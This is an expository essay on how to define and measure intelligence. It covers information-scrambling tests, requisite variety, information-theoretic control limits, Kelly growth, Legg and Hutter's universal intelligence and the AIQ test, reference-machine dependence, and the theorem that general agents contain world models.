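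The observer could also remove the cue and let the agent do its best without it. *The fitness value of information* (Donaldson-Matasci, Bergstrom and Lachmann, 2010) uses this comparison, which is standard in decision theory. The value of a cue is the best average result with it minus the best without it. In the four-patch example, scrambling and removal both give 0.70 − 0.25 = 0.45, but their results can differ. Suppose the food is in the north patch 40 per cent of the time and in each of the others 20 per cent, and the cue is as accurate as before. Without a cue, the agent can go north every day and eat 40 per cent of the time. With a scrambled cue that it still trusts, it eats only about 27 per cent of the time. Scrambling measures how much the agent's present policy relies on the cue, while removal measures how much the cue is worth to an agent that can adapt.

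### Tightening the clause

Without such a test, the clause about information excludes nothing. *Intelligence as Information Processing* counts people as information processors because an observer can describe their perceptions as inputs and their actions as outputs. By that standard, a puddle is also an information processor, because an observer can describe sunlight as its input and vapour as its output.

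Djordjevic (2026), in *Intelligence as Useful Structure*, raises this problem for physical accounts of intelligence. Crystals, flames and hurricanes all build or maintain order, and some such systems retain information about their surroundings, yet hardly anyone considers them intelligent. Djordjevic proposes a "usefulness filter", which counts only the information that bears on a system's survival or goal. In a small example, one binary variable determines which action keeps an agent safe and another is irrelevant. An agent that stores only the irrelevant variable holds 1 bit, as much as an agent that stores only the relevant one, but it has no useful information and acts correctly only half the time.

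When the filter is applied to Gershenson's clause, the information must be about something that affects the goal, the agent's actions must depend on that information, and σ must fall when someone breaks this dependence. The puddle fails because no goal that anyone would seriously assign to it depends on such a link. A ball in a valley is harder to exclude, because the direction it rolls depends on the slope, and it would not reach the bottom if someone could scramble that dependence.

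One could exclude the ball by also requiring that an observer be able to change the signal without changing the forces that move the system. If someone holds a candle to a thermostat's sensor, the thermostat turns off the heat in a cold room. A false scent will send the agent to an empty patch. But the ball responds directly to the slope, so nobody can give it a false signal without changing the slope itself. This requirement goes beyond Gershenson's wording and still admits the thermostat, but it lets an experimenter check whether a system "transforms information".

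### An agent with a good habit

Suppose a second agent lives where the food is in the north patch on 70 per cent of days and in each of the other patches on 10 per cent. It goes north every morning. Its σ is 0.7, the same as the cue-following agent's, but scrambling any cue does not change this score. Because the agent always goes to the same place, its choice has no mutual information with the location of that day's food. It therefore fails the information clause, at least if the observer considers only what it does each day.

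Yet the habit fits the agent's environment well. The uncertainty about the food there is only 1.36 bits, compared with 2 bits if all four patches were equally likely. The habit exploits this difference of 0.64 bits, which is exactly as much information as the cue supplies to the first agent. Something must explain the fit. Perhaps a designer surveyed the patches and built the agent to go north. Or perhaps its ancestors included some with each of the four habits, and those that did not go north starved more often. Rivoire and Leibler (2010), in *The Value of Information for Populations in Varying Environments*, distinguish information that individuals acquire from their environment from information that they inherit. They suggest that an inherited rule for choosing actions can be seen as information about the environment encoded in the organism.

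To find out whether the designer or the ancestors processed the information that raised σ, the observer can widen the boundary to include them, as Kenton and colleagues do with the thermostat, and scramble again. For a designer, the observer swaps in the survey of a different place. For a lineage, the observer chooses the parents of each generation at random, so that eating well no longer leads to more offspring. If the resulting agents no longer go to the best patch, the design process or the lineage was using information to raise σ.

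The observer could also move the food. If the south patch becomes the favoured one, the second agent's σ falls to 0.1 and stays there, though its lineage may recover over several generations. The first agent's σ stays at 0.7 because the scent moves with the food.

But the first agent also relies on a rule it inherited or learned earlier, "go where the scent is strongest", which would fail where the wind carries the scent into the next patch. It seems best to credit an agent with the information it uses while the observer is scoring it, and to credit its designer or ancestors with the rest. A robot vacuum cleaner that follows a fixed path round a room would then get no credit for the path, however well its engineers designed it.

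### Meaningful bits

Some biologists and philosophers would put more weight on history, holding that a trait carries meaningful information if natural selection favoured it because it correlated with certain conditions in the environment. On this view, a frog snaps at small black spots because such spots have usually been flies, so the spots mean flies. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, object that this account does not apply to systems that never underwent selection, and they want a definition that depends on how a system behaves in its environment now, whatever its origin.

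They define meaningful, or "semantic", information as the information about its environment that a system needs in order to go on existing. The procedure is a general form of the scrambling test:

1. Divide the world into a system and its environment, and choose a period of time.
2. Choose a viability function, a number for how far the system exists at a given moment.
3. Let the system and its environment run, and record the viability at the end.
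4. Start again with the correlations between system and environment scrambled, and subtract the viability that results.

In symbols, the value of the information is

ΔV = V(actual) − V(scrambled)

They use minus the entropy of the system's state as V. An organism is alive in only a minute fraction of the possible arrangements of its atoms, so if its state is spread over very many arrangements, it is unlikely to be alive.

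Kolchinsky and Wolpert illustrate the test with three cases. If someone swaps rocks between fields, the rocks are no more likely to crumble within a year, so the information has almost no value for them. Hurricanes need a constant supply of energy from warm water, but if someone could move them to other warm seas, they would be about as intact an hour later as if they had stayed. A bird that has hidden food in a forest and remembers where can't find its stores if someone moves it to a random forest, so it is more likely to die. The test therefore separates birds from hurricanes, though both sustain themselves with outside energy.

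The value can also be negative. A mutant bacterium that senses food and swims away from it would do better with scrambled information. In the four-patch example, an agent that picks one of the three patches other than the one the cue indicates eats on only 10 per cent of days, and scrambling the cue raises its σ to 0.25.

To count the meaningful bits, Kolchinsky and Wolpert scramble only part of the information and look for the smallest amount they can leave intact without changing the system's viability. For example, a system might have 1 bit about which of two places holds food and 1,000 bits about things that don't affect its viability. All 1,000 can be scrambled without changing its viability, so only 1 of the 1,001 bits is meaningful.

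In a simulation, food is in one of five places in a row. The agent starts in the middle, knows exactly where the food is, and can eat anything within one step. It has log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits of information about the food. But it can immediately reach food in any of the three middle places, so it only needs to know whether the food is at the left end, in the middle three places or at the right end, which takes about 1.37 bits.

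This count has no sign, so an agent that flees from food can have as many meaningful bits as one that finds it. An observer needs the value as well as the count to tell whether information raised σ.

The agent that follows the scent has no information about the food when the day begins, so scrambling the initial correlations would not show whether following the scent raised its score. For such cases, Kolchinsky and Wolpert's second version of the test scrambles the information that flows from the environment to the system during the run.

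Whether the habit of always going north appears to contain information depends on which agents and places the observer compares. If the north patch is best everywhere, moving agents between places changes nothing, and the habit appears to contain no information. Suppose instead that each of the four patches is best in a quarter of the places, and that each agent always goes to the patch that is best where it lives. After a random swap, an agent's habit fits its new home a quarter of the time, so average σ falls from 0.7 to 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.25. The habit now appears to contain a lot of information, although the agent that goes north is the same in both comparisons. Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge that their measures depend on this choice and on the choices of boundary and period. They suggest that an observer could make all three less subjective by looking for the choices that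 give the most meaningful information.

They criticise definitions that start from an assigned goal, because the information then has meaning for the scientist rather than for the system. They concede that the scientist also chooses the viability function, but argue that such a function applies to any physical system and that almost any goal requires the agent to keep existing. That is mostly true, but a honeybee that stings an intruder usually dies, so its information about the intruder lowers its viability while protecting the colony. Low entropy is also a poor measure of staying alive, since a frozen bird has low entropy too. For Gershenson's purposes, an observer can keep the scrambling and replace viability with whatever σ she has already chosen.

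### Requisite variety

The psychiatrist Ross Ashby connected information with survival much earlier, in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), a textbook on control in animals and machines. He described regulators, which keep essential variables such as body temperature within safe limits despite disturbances. A tortoise's shell does this passively, blocking blows of every kind without any information about the attack. A fencer without armour may also survive, but has to watch the opponent for the information needed to meet each thrust with the right parry.

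Ashby noticed that the better a regulator works, the less information the outcome contains about the disturbances it counteracted. He imagined a buyer testing two heated water baths against similar disturbances. The better bath is the one whose temperature record doesn't show when the cold draughts came. An observer looking for information therefore has to examine the regulator's actions, such as a thermostat's switching or a fencer's parries.

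Ashby expressed the limits of regulation as a game. One player chooses a row of a table, and the other, the regulator, sees the row and chooses a column. The entry in that row and column is the outcome. No outcome appears twice in the same column, so if the regulator chooses the same column for two different rows, it gets two different outcomes. Ashby proved that with r rows and c columns, the regulator cannot reduce the number of different outcomes below r/c. He called this the law of requisite variety.

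For example, suppose a token is equally likely to be at any of eight positions on a ring, and a controller can turn the ring. Any given turn moves tokens at different positions to different positions, as the law requires. A controller that sees the token perfectly but has only two turns, such as no turn and a half turn, can only reduce the possible positions to 8/2 = 4. With four suitable turns, two positions remain. To bring the token to the same position every time, the controller needs all eight turns.

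Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives a version that also allows for passive protection:

V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

Here V(D) is the variety of the disturbances, V(R) that of the regulator's actions, V(E) that of the outcomes, and K is the variety that something like a shell absorbs. People often leave out K when they quote the law, which wrongly implies that a regulator always needs as many actions as there are disturbances. A bacterium can only increase or decrease its random movement, yet it finds food and avoids poisons in a complicated environment. An observer therefore can't infer the best a system could do just by counting its actions.

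### What a bit can do for a controller

A controller's knowledge limits it as well as its repertoire. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, compare "open-loop" control, which acts without looking at the system, with "closed-loop" control, which looks first. They proved that

ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X;C)

where ΔH is the number of bits by which control reduces uncertainty about the system's state, and I(X;C) is the mutual information between that state, X, and the state of the controller, C. In other words, each bit that a controller gathers can remove at most one bit of uncertainty beyond what it could have removed without looking.

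On the ring, turning without looking removes no uncertainty, because every position is still equally likely afterwards. ΔH_open is therefore 0, and the uncertainty stays at 3 bits. If a sensor shows which half of the ring holds the token, the controller can make a half turn whenever the token is in the far half. The token then has four possible positions, so 1 bit of information has removed 1 bit of uncertainty. A sensor that supplies 2 bits lets the controller reduce the possible positions to two, and 3 bits are enough to put the token in the same place every time.

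If the token lies in a tray instead, the controller can tilt the tray so that the token slides into one corner wherever it started. The uncertainty falls from 3 bits to 0 without the controller having any information about the token's position. So a fall in uncertainty alone is not evidence of information processing. But the theorem lets an observer calculate the minimum information a controller must have had. If a controller removes 3 bits of uncertainty, and no blind action could have removed more than 1, it must have had at least 2 bits of information.

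The minimum is correct only if the observer works out the best blind action correctly. *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, a longer paper by Touchette and Lloyd, explains that she must consider every possible starting distribution, not just the actual one. Suppose that one lever moves a token from any of positions 1 to 4 to position 1 and leaves other tokens alone. A second lever moves a token from any of positions 5 to 8 to position 1, and shifts tokens from the first four positions to the last four. Either lever, pulled blindly, reduces the uncertainty from 3 bits to 2. A controller with one bit of information, which half holds the token, can choose the right lever and remove all 3 bits, 2 more than a blind pull does. This is within the limit because the first lever removes 2 bits when the token is certain to be in the first half, so the correct value of ΔH_open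 is 2, and the limit is 2 + 1 = 3.

Touchette and Lloyd also considered chaotic systems, in which small differences grow quickly. If every available action increases the uncertainty by at least 1 bit per step, the controller needs at least 1 bit of new information at each step to stop the uncertainty from growing. In general, however, the bound applies to single actions. *Information based approach to stochastic control problems* (2019) calls the version for several steps very weak, because it guarantees only that some strategy obeys the bound, and other strategies may break it.

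The bound also concerns how much uncertainty the controller removes, not whether it reaches its goal. A controller that always brings the token to position 5 has removed all the uncertainty, but if the goal was position 1, its σ is 0. Touchette and Lloyd describe the ability to limit entropy as a prerequisite of control, not the whole of it. According to *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021), Delvenne and Sandberg later extended the analysis to a broader class of costs, which brings it closer to the question of whether the controller reached its goal.

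### Information and growth

In one important case, bits do convert directly into success. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, imagined a gambler with a private wire that carries the results of baseball games before anyone else hears them. The teams are equally matched and the bets pay even money. If the wire is always right, the gambler can stake everything and double his money each time. If it is sometimes wrong, staking everything still gives the highest average winnings, but it will ruin him sooner or later. Kelly showed that if the wire is right with probability q and wrong with probability p, the best fixed share to stake makes the gambler's money grow at a rate of

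G = 1 + p log₂ p + q log₂ q

doublings per game, which is exactly the information that the wire carries. A gambler whose wire is right 90 per cent of the time should stake 80 per cent of his money. It then grows by 0.53 doublings, or about 44 per cent, per game in the long run.

Donaldson-Matasci and colleagues apply this to organisms in unpredictable environments, such as desert plants whose seeds die if they sprout in a drought. To adapt the four-patch example, suppose that a population spreads its offspring over the patches each year, that only those in the right patch survive, and that all of them receive the same cue. If they all follow it, the population dies out the first time the cue is wrong. It grows fastest in the long run if 70 per cent go to the patch that the cue names and 10 per cent to each of the others. In 70 per cent of years, 0.7 of the offspring survive, and in the rest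 0.1 do, so on average survival contributes

0.7 log₂ 0.7 + 0.3 log₂ 0.1 ≈ −1.36

to the growth rate. With no cue, the population does best by sending a quarter to each patch, which contributes log₂ 0.25 = −2. The cue is therefore worth 0.64 doublings a year, exactly its mutual information with the food.

Bergstrom and Lachmann pointed out in an earlier paper with the same title that the sizes of the payoffs cancel out in such calculations. If every survivor left twice as many offspring, the cue would add more offspring in a single year but still add 0.64 doublings to the growth rate.

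The result here also depends on whether the agent is a single offspring or the lineage. An average offspring in this population has a 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 52 per cent chance of survival, compared with 70 per cent if all of them follow the cue. Following the cue therefore gives the higher σ for a single offspring, but spreading out gives the higher σ for the lineage.

When the wrong choice is not fatal, the cue is usually worth less than its mutual information. In one example, wet and dry years are equally likely. Plants suited to wet years leave 5 offspring in a wet year and 1 in a dry one, and plants suited to dry years leave 3 in a dry year and 1 in a wet one. A perfect forecast carries 1 bit but adds only about 0.65 doublings, because a lineage without the forecast never does very badly. Donaldson-Matasci and colleagues prove that, in their model,

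ΔG = I(E;C) − (D_with − D_without)

where E is the environment and C is the cue. Each D measures how far the best available strategy falls short of spreading its bets in proportion to the probabilities, with the cue or without it. They show that D_with is never smaller than D_without, so the gain in growth can't exceed the mutual information.

This limit assumes that everyone receives the same cue. If each offspring smells the food for itself and makes its mistakes independently, 70 per cent of a large population survives every year. Survival then contributes log₂ 0.7 ≈ −0.51, a gain of about 1.49 doublings from a sense of smell that gives each individual only 0.64 bits. Rivoire and Leibler showed that populations can exceed the limit this way, and Kobayashi and Sughiyama (2019), in *Fitness Gain of Individually Sensed Information by Cells*, found that signals which individuals sense separately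 are always worth more, on average, than their mutual information. A higher limit still applies. *Informations in models of evolutionary dynamics* (2015) explains that the relevant information is what is available to the whole population from the environment, not what gets through one individual's sensor. If the scent is always in the right patch and only the noses make mistakes, 2 bits are available.

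The link between bits and growth also depends on reinvestment. Kelly gave the example of a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings. He should then bet the dollar on whatever has the highest expected return, and his long-run gain no longer equals the information rate. Most satisfaction scores are like the weekly dollar because they don't compound; keeping a room warm tonight doesn't multiply the score available tomorrow.

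### More information, less satisfaction

All these bounds limit how much an agent can gain from information, but they do not guarantee that it gains anything. The lamp in the earlier example with four doors carries 1 bit and lets an animal eat half the time. The scent carries only 0.64 bits, but an agent that follows it eats 70 per cent of the time. The scent is more useful to an agent that can make only one visit because it singles out one patch, while the lamp rules out two doors but does not distinguish between the other two.

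An agent can also use a lot of information badly. If it learns exactly where the food is but always goes to the patch next to it, it uses 2 bits and gets no food. Or the information may be irrelevant. Donaldson-Matasci and colleagues observe that the time of sunrise on Mars can contain as many bits as the time of sunrise on Earth, though hardly any organism on Earth has a use for it. Useful information may also have diminishing returns. In the two-state model in *Information and fitness in two-state systems* (2025), each additional bit adds less to a population's growth than the one before.

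Extra information can't hurt an agent that makes the best possible use of it and needs no resources to collect it, because such an agent can ignore it. But *Ignorance can be evolutionarily beneficial* points out that real organisms use resources to collect information, and may do better without it. An observer therefore has to measure how much σ falls when she scrambles the bits an agent uses, rather than rank agents by how many bits they use.

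The size of that fall doesn't show how an agent gets from a cue to an action. An agent that looks up each scent in a four-entry table passes the scrambling test as easily as one that reasons about the wind, as long as the observer presents only scents in the table.

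## Choosing the range of situations to test

Gershenson's definition concerns one goal in one setting, so a thermostat can satisfy it. An observer who thinks an intelligent agent should be able to do more than one thing has to test the agent in several situations and decide how much each one counts.

Goertzel's criterion of complex goals in complex environments is about difficulty, and a chess computer can meet it. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, require breadth instead. They point out that the chess champion Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player if the rules of chess changed, while IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it. They then express "a wide range of environments" as a formula.

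### Reward as the goal

Their framework is reinforcement learning. The agent sends an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward from 0 to 1. The goal is always to collect reward, but what earns it depends on the environment. People train dogs the same way. The dog always wants treats, and its owner decides whether it has to sit or fetch to get one. An "environment" in this sense therefore includes a situation and a goal.

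In one of their examples, someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and the agent wins both if it correctly guesses how many will land heads. With fair coins, an agent that always guesses one head is right half the time, which is the best anyone can do. If each coin instead lands heads 80 per cent of the time, guessing one head wins only 32 per cent of rounds, while guessing two wins 64 per cent. An agent that keeps track of the results and adjusts its guess will do well with either pair of coins, but an observer who tests only with fair coins will give it about the same score as the agent that always guesses one.

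The agent's score in an environment is V, the total reward it can expect to collect. Legg and Hutter admit only environments where the total reward never exceeds 1, so V runs from 0 to 1, like σ. With this limit, they also don't have to choose how quickly later rewards lose value, because each environment has its own schedule of rewards.

### Weighting every environment

Legg and Hutter include every environment whose probabilities a computer program could calculate. There are infinitely many of these, so they cannot all have the same weight. Equal weights would not help much anyway, because the "no free lunch" theorems show, roughly, that all methods do equally well on average when every possible problem counts equally. Some critics concluded from this that universal intelligence is impossible. Legg and Hutter reply that the theorems do not apply because their definition weights environments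 unequally.

Legg and Hutter give more weight to simpler environments because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Someone who sees the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8, followed by 58. Agents that expect simple patterns should do well on average, though not always. Legg and Hutter imagine a man who hands over $10 each time a player says yes, but shoots anyone who says yes in the thirteenth round. A player not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might survive by luck, but saying yes would still be the intelligent choice.

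To measure simplicity, they use Kolmogorov complexity, K, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces something on a chosen reference machine. The reference machine is an idealised computer that can run any program. A trillion zeros have a low complexity because a short loop can print them. A trillion random coin tosses almost certainly have a high one, since no program much shorter than the list itself would reproduce them. Legg and Hutter apply the same measure to the programs that describe environments, and define the universal intelligence of an agent π as

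Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

where the sum is over all the environments μ. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so one that needs a ten-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024.

The formula ranks simple agents sensibly. Deep Blue scores very low because it fails at almost everything except chess, which has a tiny weight because it takes a fairly long program to describe. A program that only records which action has brought the best reward after each observation scores higher. It will miss some simple patterns, such as an environment that rewards the agent whenever it does something different from last time, so a program that remembers two rounds scores higher. A program that also plans two rounds ahead scores higher again. For example, it will climb a playground slide, which brings no reward, to slide down, which brings 16 times the reward of sitting at the bottom.

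AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter defined earlier, gets the highest score. It considers every environment that fits what it has seen so far, weights each by its simplicity, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward.

Nobody can calculate Υ, however, because nobody can calculate K in general. To be sure that a program is the shortest one that produces a certain output, we would have to rule out every shorter program. Some of those programs run forever, and no procedure can always tell which. We can find a short program for an environment, but there might be a shorter one.

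Legg and Hutter reply that they have given a definition, not a test. They compare it to the definition of a random sequence as one without any pattern. We can check a sequence only for a limited number of patterns, but if we defined randomness as passing those checks, someone could construct a regular sequence that passed them all. This is a fair defence of Υ as an ideal, but Υ is not an operational definition, because an observer who tried to apply it would never finish.

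### A test made of random programs

Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, turned the formula into a test that they could run, called the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ). They noticed that if a computer writes programs at random, short ones come up more often than long ones in about the right proportion. The observer can therefore average over random programs without calculating any complexities. For their reference machine they adapted BF, a programming language with only eight symbols, and added a ninth that produces a random value. The test runs as follows:

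1. Generate a random program, symbol by symbol, until the symbol that ends it comes up.
2. Let the agent interact with the program, which reads the agent's actions and returns an observation and a reward between −100 and 100.
3. Discard the program if it ever takes more than 1,000 steps to respond.
4. Run the program again with the rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random averages zero.
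5. Repeat with many programs and average the rewards.

They tested several learning programs, most of them on 10,000 samples. When each trial lasted 100,000 rounds, the programs ranked in the order they expected. Random actions scored zero. A program that tracked the average reward of each action but ignored its observations did better, and three versions of Q-learning, which estimates how good each action is in each situation, did better still. MC-AIXI, a practical approximation of AIXI, scored highest, but it learned slowly, and its score fell more than the others' when the trials were shorter. More planning consistently raised its score, while enlarging its model of the environment seemed to stop helping beyond a certain size.

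The AIQ mostly uses simple environments. Nearly 40 per cent of the environment programs had ten symbols or fewer, and Legg and Veness found the shortest ones uninteresting. Once programs reached about 30 symbols, many of the environments seemed incomprehensible to them.

Vadinský (2018), in *Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems*, repeated the experiments and got similar results for the simpler programs but different ones for MC-AIXI. Legg and Veness had found that changing the number of available actions made no qualitative difference, but in Vadinský's experiments it seemed to have some effect. He judged the test reliable overall, but thought its environments might be too simple to reveal the differences between agents. In a review from the same year, *An Overview of Approaches Evaluating Intelligence of Artificial Systems*, he still considered the test the best practical candidate.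 Vadinský and Zeman (2024), in *Towards Evaluating Policy Optimisation Agents Using Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test*, later used it to test two agents that learn with neural networks. With enough training, these agents reached about the same maximum score as ordinary Q-learning, but scores differed greatly when training was short. The AIQ may therefore reflect how quickly agents learn simple environments more than how well they would eventually handle hard ones.

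The range of situations can be defined without random programs. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) replaces the infinite sum with a finite list of tasks, each with a weight and a score from 0 to 1. The total can be calculated, but someone has to choose the tasks and weights.

### The observer returns

Legg and Hutter wanted a measure that did not depend on any culture or species, so they used complexity to set the weights instead of having a person choose them. But they measured complexity by program length, which depends on the programming language. If the reference machine works like Lisp, a language designed around lists, environments that involve lists have short programs and count for more. A machine that resembles Prolog, a language designed around logical rules, would instead give more weight to environments with a logical structure.

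An invented example shows how much the choice of reference machine can matter. Agents A and B face three environments. The shortest programs for these environments are 1, 2 and 3 bits long on one reference machine, and 3, 2 and 1 bits long on another.

| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Environment 3 | Weighted totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's score | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | |
| B's score | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | |
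| Weights on the first machine | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | A 0.525, B 0.500 |
| Weights on the second machine | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/2 | A 0.263, B 0.650 |

Agent A wins on the first machine and agent B wins on the second, although neither agent has changed. A wins only if the first environment has more than about 55 per cent of the total weight.

Two reference machines can run each other's programs through a translator, so their measures of complexity differ by at most the length of a translator. A few bits hardly matter to the complexity of a long string, but each bit can double or halve a weight, so a ten-bit translator can change a weight by a factor of 1,024. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) finds the same problem in guarantees for programs that learn to predict. Changing the reference machine preserves the form of the guarantees, but their constants grow exponentially with the length of the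 translator.

Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that the ranking of agents can change with the reference machine. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Leike and Hutter proved that some reference machines give AIXI a score close to 0 while other agents score close to 1.

They defined an environment that gives no reward forever after if the agent's first action is the one AIXI takes, and the maximum reward forever after if it is any other. They then chose a reference machine that gives this environment 99 per cent of the weight. On that machine, AIXI scores at most 0.01, and any agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.99. They also proved that for any policy a computer can follow, even doing nothing, some reference machine gives that policy an intelligence score very close to the maximum.

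The reference machine affects AIXI's behaviour as well as its score, because AIXI uses a reference machine to judge which environments are likely. Leike and Hutter describe a machine that makes AIXI assign a very high probability to losing all future reward if it departs from some fixed routine. As long as the routine yields reasonably high reward, AIXI never departs from it and so never gets the evidence that would correct this estimate. A program that only predicts would recover from similarly bad initial probabilities after a limited number of errors, because it receives the right answer whatever it predicted, whereas an agent observes only the results of the actions it takes. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory" of intelligence, which depends on the choice of machine.

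With a short list of environments, an observer can sometimes avoid weights by finding an agent that does at least as well as its rivals in every environment and better in at least one. But Leike and Hutter proved that no agent beats another in this way over all computable environments. If a difference in behaviour gives one agent an advantage in one environment, another environment rewards the opposite behaviour.

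### How much the machine matters in practice

One reply is that these machines are contrived and nobody would choose them. Legg and Hutter expected that switching between simple machines would make little difference to highly intelligent agents. Legg and Veness found that minor changes to the BF language hardly affected their results, but they tried only BF and its variants, and described the result as a single data point. They also noted that very capable agents should do well on any machine if they can practise on samples of the test first. An agent that had practised in Leike and Hutter's environment, for instance, could learn which first action to avoid.

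One suggested rule for excluding contrived machines is to allow only those with short translators to and from some standard machine. Leike and Hutter reply that somebody then has to choose the standard. The rule would also have to be very strict, because they can make AIXI stick to a routine whenever its expected reward from the routine exceeds 0.01, using a machine that needs only seven extra bits to run the standard machine's programs. The translator in the other direction mainly has to describe the standard machine and the routine, so it is short if both are simple. Markus Müller tried to derive weights from the machines themselves, favouring those that others can easily simulate, but proved that this process never settles on a stable set of weights.

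Other researchers look for a machine that is good enough without being uniquely right. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) argues, in the context of prediction, that people only need to agree on a "Schelling point", an obvious choice they can converge on. According to *From Grind to Grasp* (2026), Sunehag and Hutter started with one machine and built better ones by giving shorter descriptions to the programs that proved most useful. Both approaches are reasonable, but the first depends on people agreeing, and the second on a judgement about what is useful.

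*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor as a reason to give simple ones more weight. Another objection to this weighting is that complex environments can be easy. Legg and Hutter themselves describe a complex environment that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does, and they still weight it by its complexity. Hernández-Orallo (2014), in *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests*, explores weights that depend on difficulty, measured by how complex a policy must be to do acceptably well.

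This builds on an earlier test, the C-test, in which people or programs continue sequences such as a, d, g, j. Each question has one answer that is much simpler than the others, which makes the test less sensitive to the reference machine. The test's measure of complexity counts running time as well as length, which makes it computable. But the person or program can't act on anything in the C-test, so it can't test whether they would explore.

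Legg and Veness suggest that if the reference machine is complicated, it should resemble the real world, so that each problem counts roughly in proportion to how likely it is to occur. I think this is the best advice for most purposes, though they considered such a machine too hard to build for a first test. An observer who wants to know whether a robot will manage in hospitals can list the situations that arise there and weight them by how often they occur. She should also publish the score for each situation, so that someone who runs a warehouse can apply different weights.

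### Many goals in one environment

A test can also keep the environment fixed and vary the goal. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent which succeeds at enough different goals must contain information about how its environment works. An observer can therefore check the information clause in Gershenson's definition by testing the agent on many goals, as well as by scrambling what it senses.

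They consider an agent that receives a goal as an instruction and chooses actions accordingly. A goal is a sequence of up to n steps, such as "go to the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher", or a choice between such sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine or find an engineer and report the fault. If the repair is difficult, it should look for the engineer. Their "bounded goal-conditioned agent" satisfies

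P(agent achieves the goal) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(best possible agent achieves it)

for every goal of up to n steps. If the best possible agent would succeed 80 per cent of the time and δ is 0.25, this agent has to succeed at least 60 per cent of the time.

Richens and colleagues show how to test such an agent by giving it goals and watching what it does. Suppose that pressing a button opens a gate 70 per cent of the time, and that the agent can return to the button as often as it likes. An experimenter gives it a choice between two goals for its next ten presses: the gate opens at most r times, or more than r times. The experimenter sets up the goals so that the agent's actions reveal which one it is pursuing.

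If r is 6, "more than 6" succeeds 65 per cent of the time, so the best possible agent pursues that. If r is 7, "at most 7" succeeds 62 per cent of the time, so the agent switches to that. From the switch at 7, the experimenter can infer that the gate opens on roughly seven presses out of ten, even if she has never seen the gate. By repeating this for every action in every situation, she can build a model that predicts what each action will do.

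The theorem limits the error in this model. If P is the true probability that an action leads to a certain result, and P̂ is the estimate from the agent's behaviour, then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For an event with a probability of 0.5, a perfect agent that can handle goals of 51 steps gives an estimate within 0.10 of the truth, and one that can handle 201 steps comes within 0.05. An agent with half the best possible success rate still comes within 0.10 if it can handle 101 steps. So an agent that often fails at long tasks may still contain an accurate model. For rare events, the error can be larger relative to the probability. If the true probability is 0.01, the perfect agent's error at 51 steps could be 0.02, twice the probability.

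Richens and colleagues infer the environment from an agent's behaviour and known goals, whereas the earlier methods infer the agent's goal from its behaviour and a known environment. They also dispute the common claim that the "good regulator theorem", an earlier result that Ross Ashby helped to prove in 1970, shows that any good regulator must be a model of the system it regulates. They say it shows only that, under strong assumptions, the regulator's actions are not random, which would be true even of a regulator that always does the same thing.

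They also tested their method in a simulated environment with 20 states and five possible actions. They trained agents on records of random behaviour, using longer records to produce more capable agents. As the agents learned to handle longer goals, the average error in the recovered model fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's main assumption, so the result suggests that the method does not need such a consistently capable agent. However, the environment was very small.

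### Where the link stops

The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and fixed rules, and that the agent can get from any state to any other and see exactly which state it is in. Few real environments meet all of these conditions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random and to some environments that they see only partly, and it needs goals with only two sub-goals. But if every state looks the same to the agent, the best behaviour may not depend on the probabilities, and then nobody can recover them from what the agent does.

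An agent's success at some goals does not guarantee a complete model of its environment. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) proves that if the agent is not competent over the whole set of goals, an observer can construct a wrong model in which the same behaviour would look just as competent. The observer may still be able to recover the parts of the environment where the agent does well. This is consistent with the 20-state experiment, where the model was accurate on average but not necessarily for every action.

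Richens and colleagues prove that when an agent has to achieve its goal with its very next action, even perfect behaviour reveals nothing definite about the probabilities. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work. Similarly, a thermostat can be given many goals, from 15 °C to 25 °C, but for all of them it only needs to switch the heat on when the room is too cold. Its success does not imply that it contains a model of how quickly the house warms up.

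An agent that can achieve many goals in one environment also may not be competent in a different one. According to Richens and colleagues, adapting to changes in the environment requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same one, because the agent must know which things cause which. For example, an agent might know that two lights always come on together without knowing which one triggers the other. It can plan with that knowledge while the wiring stays the same, but not after someone cuts a wire. An agent must succeed in many environments to get a high Υ, which is a stronger requirement than the one in the theorem.

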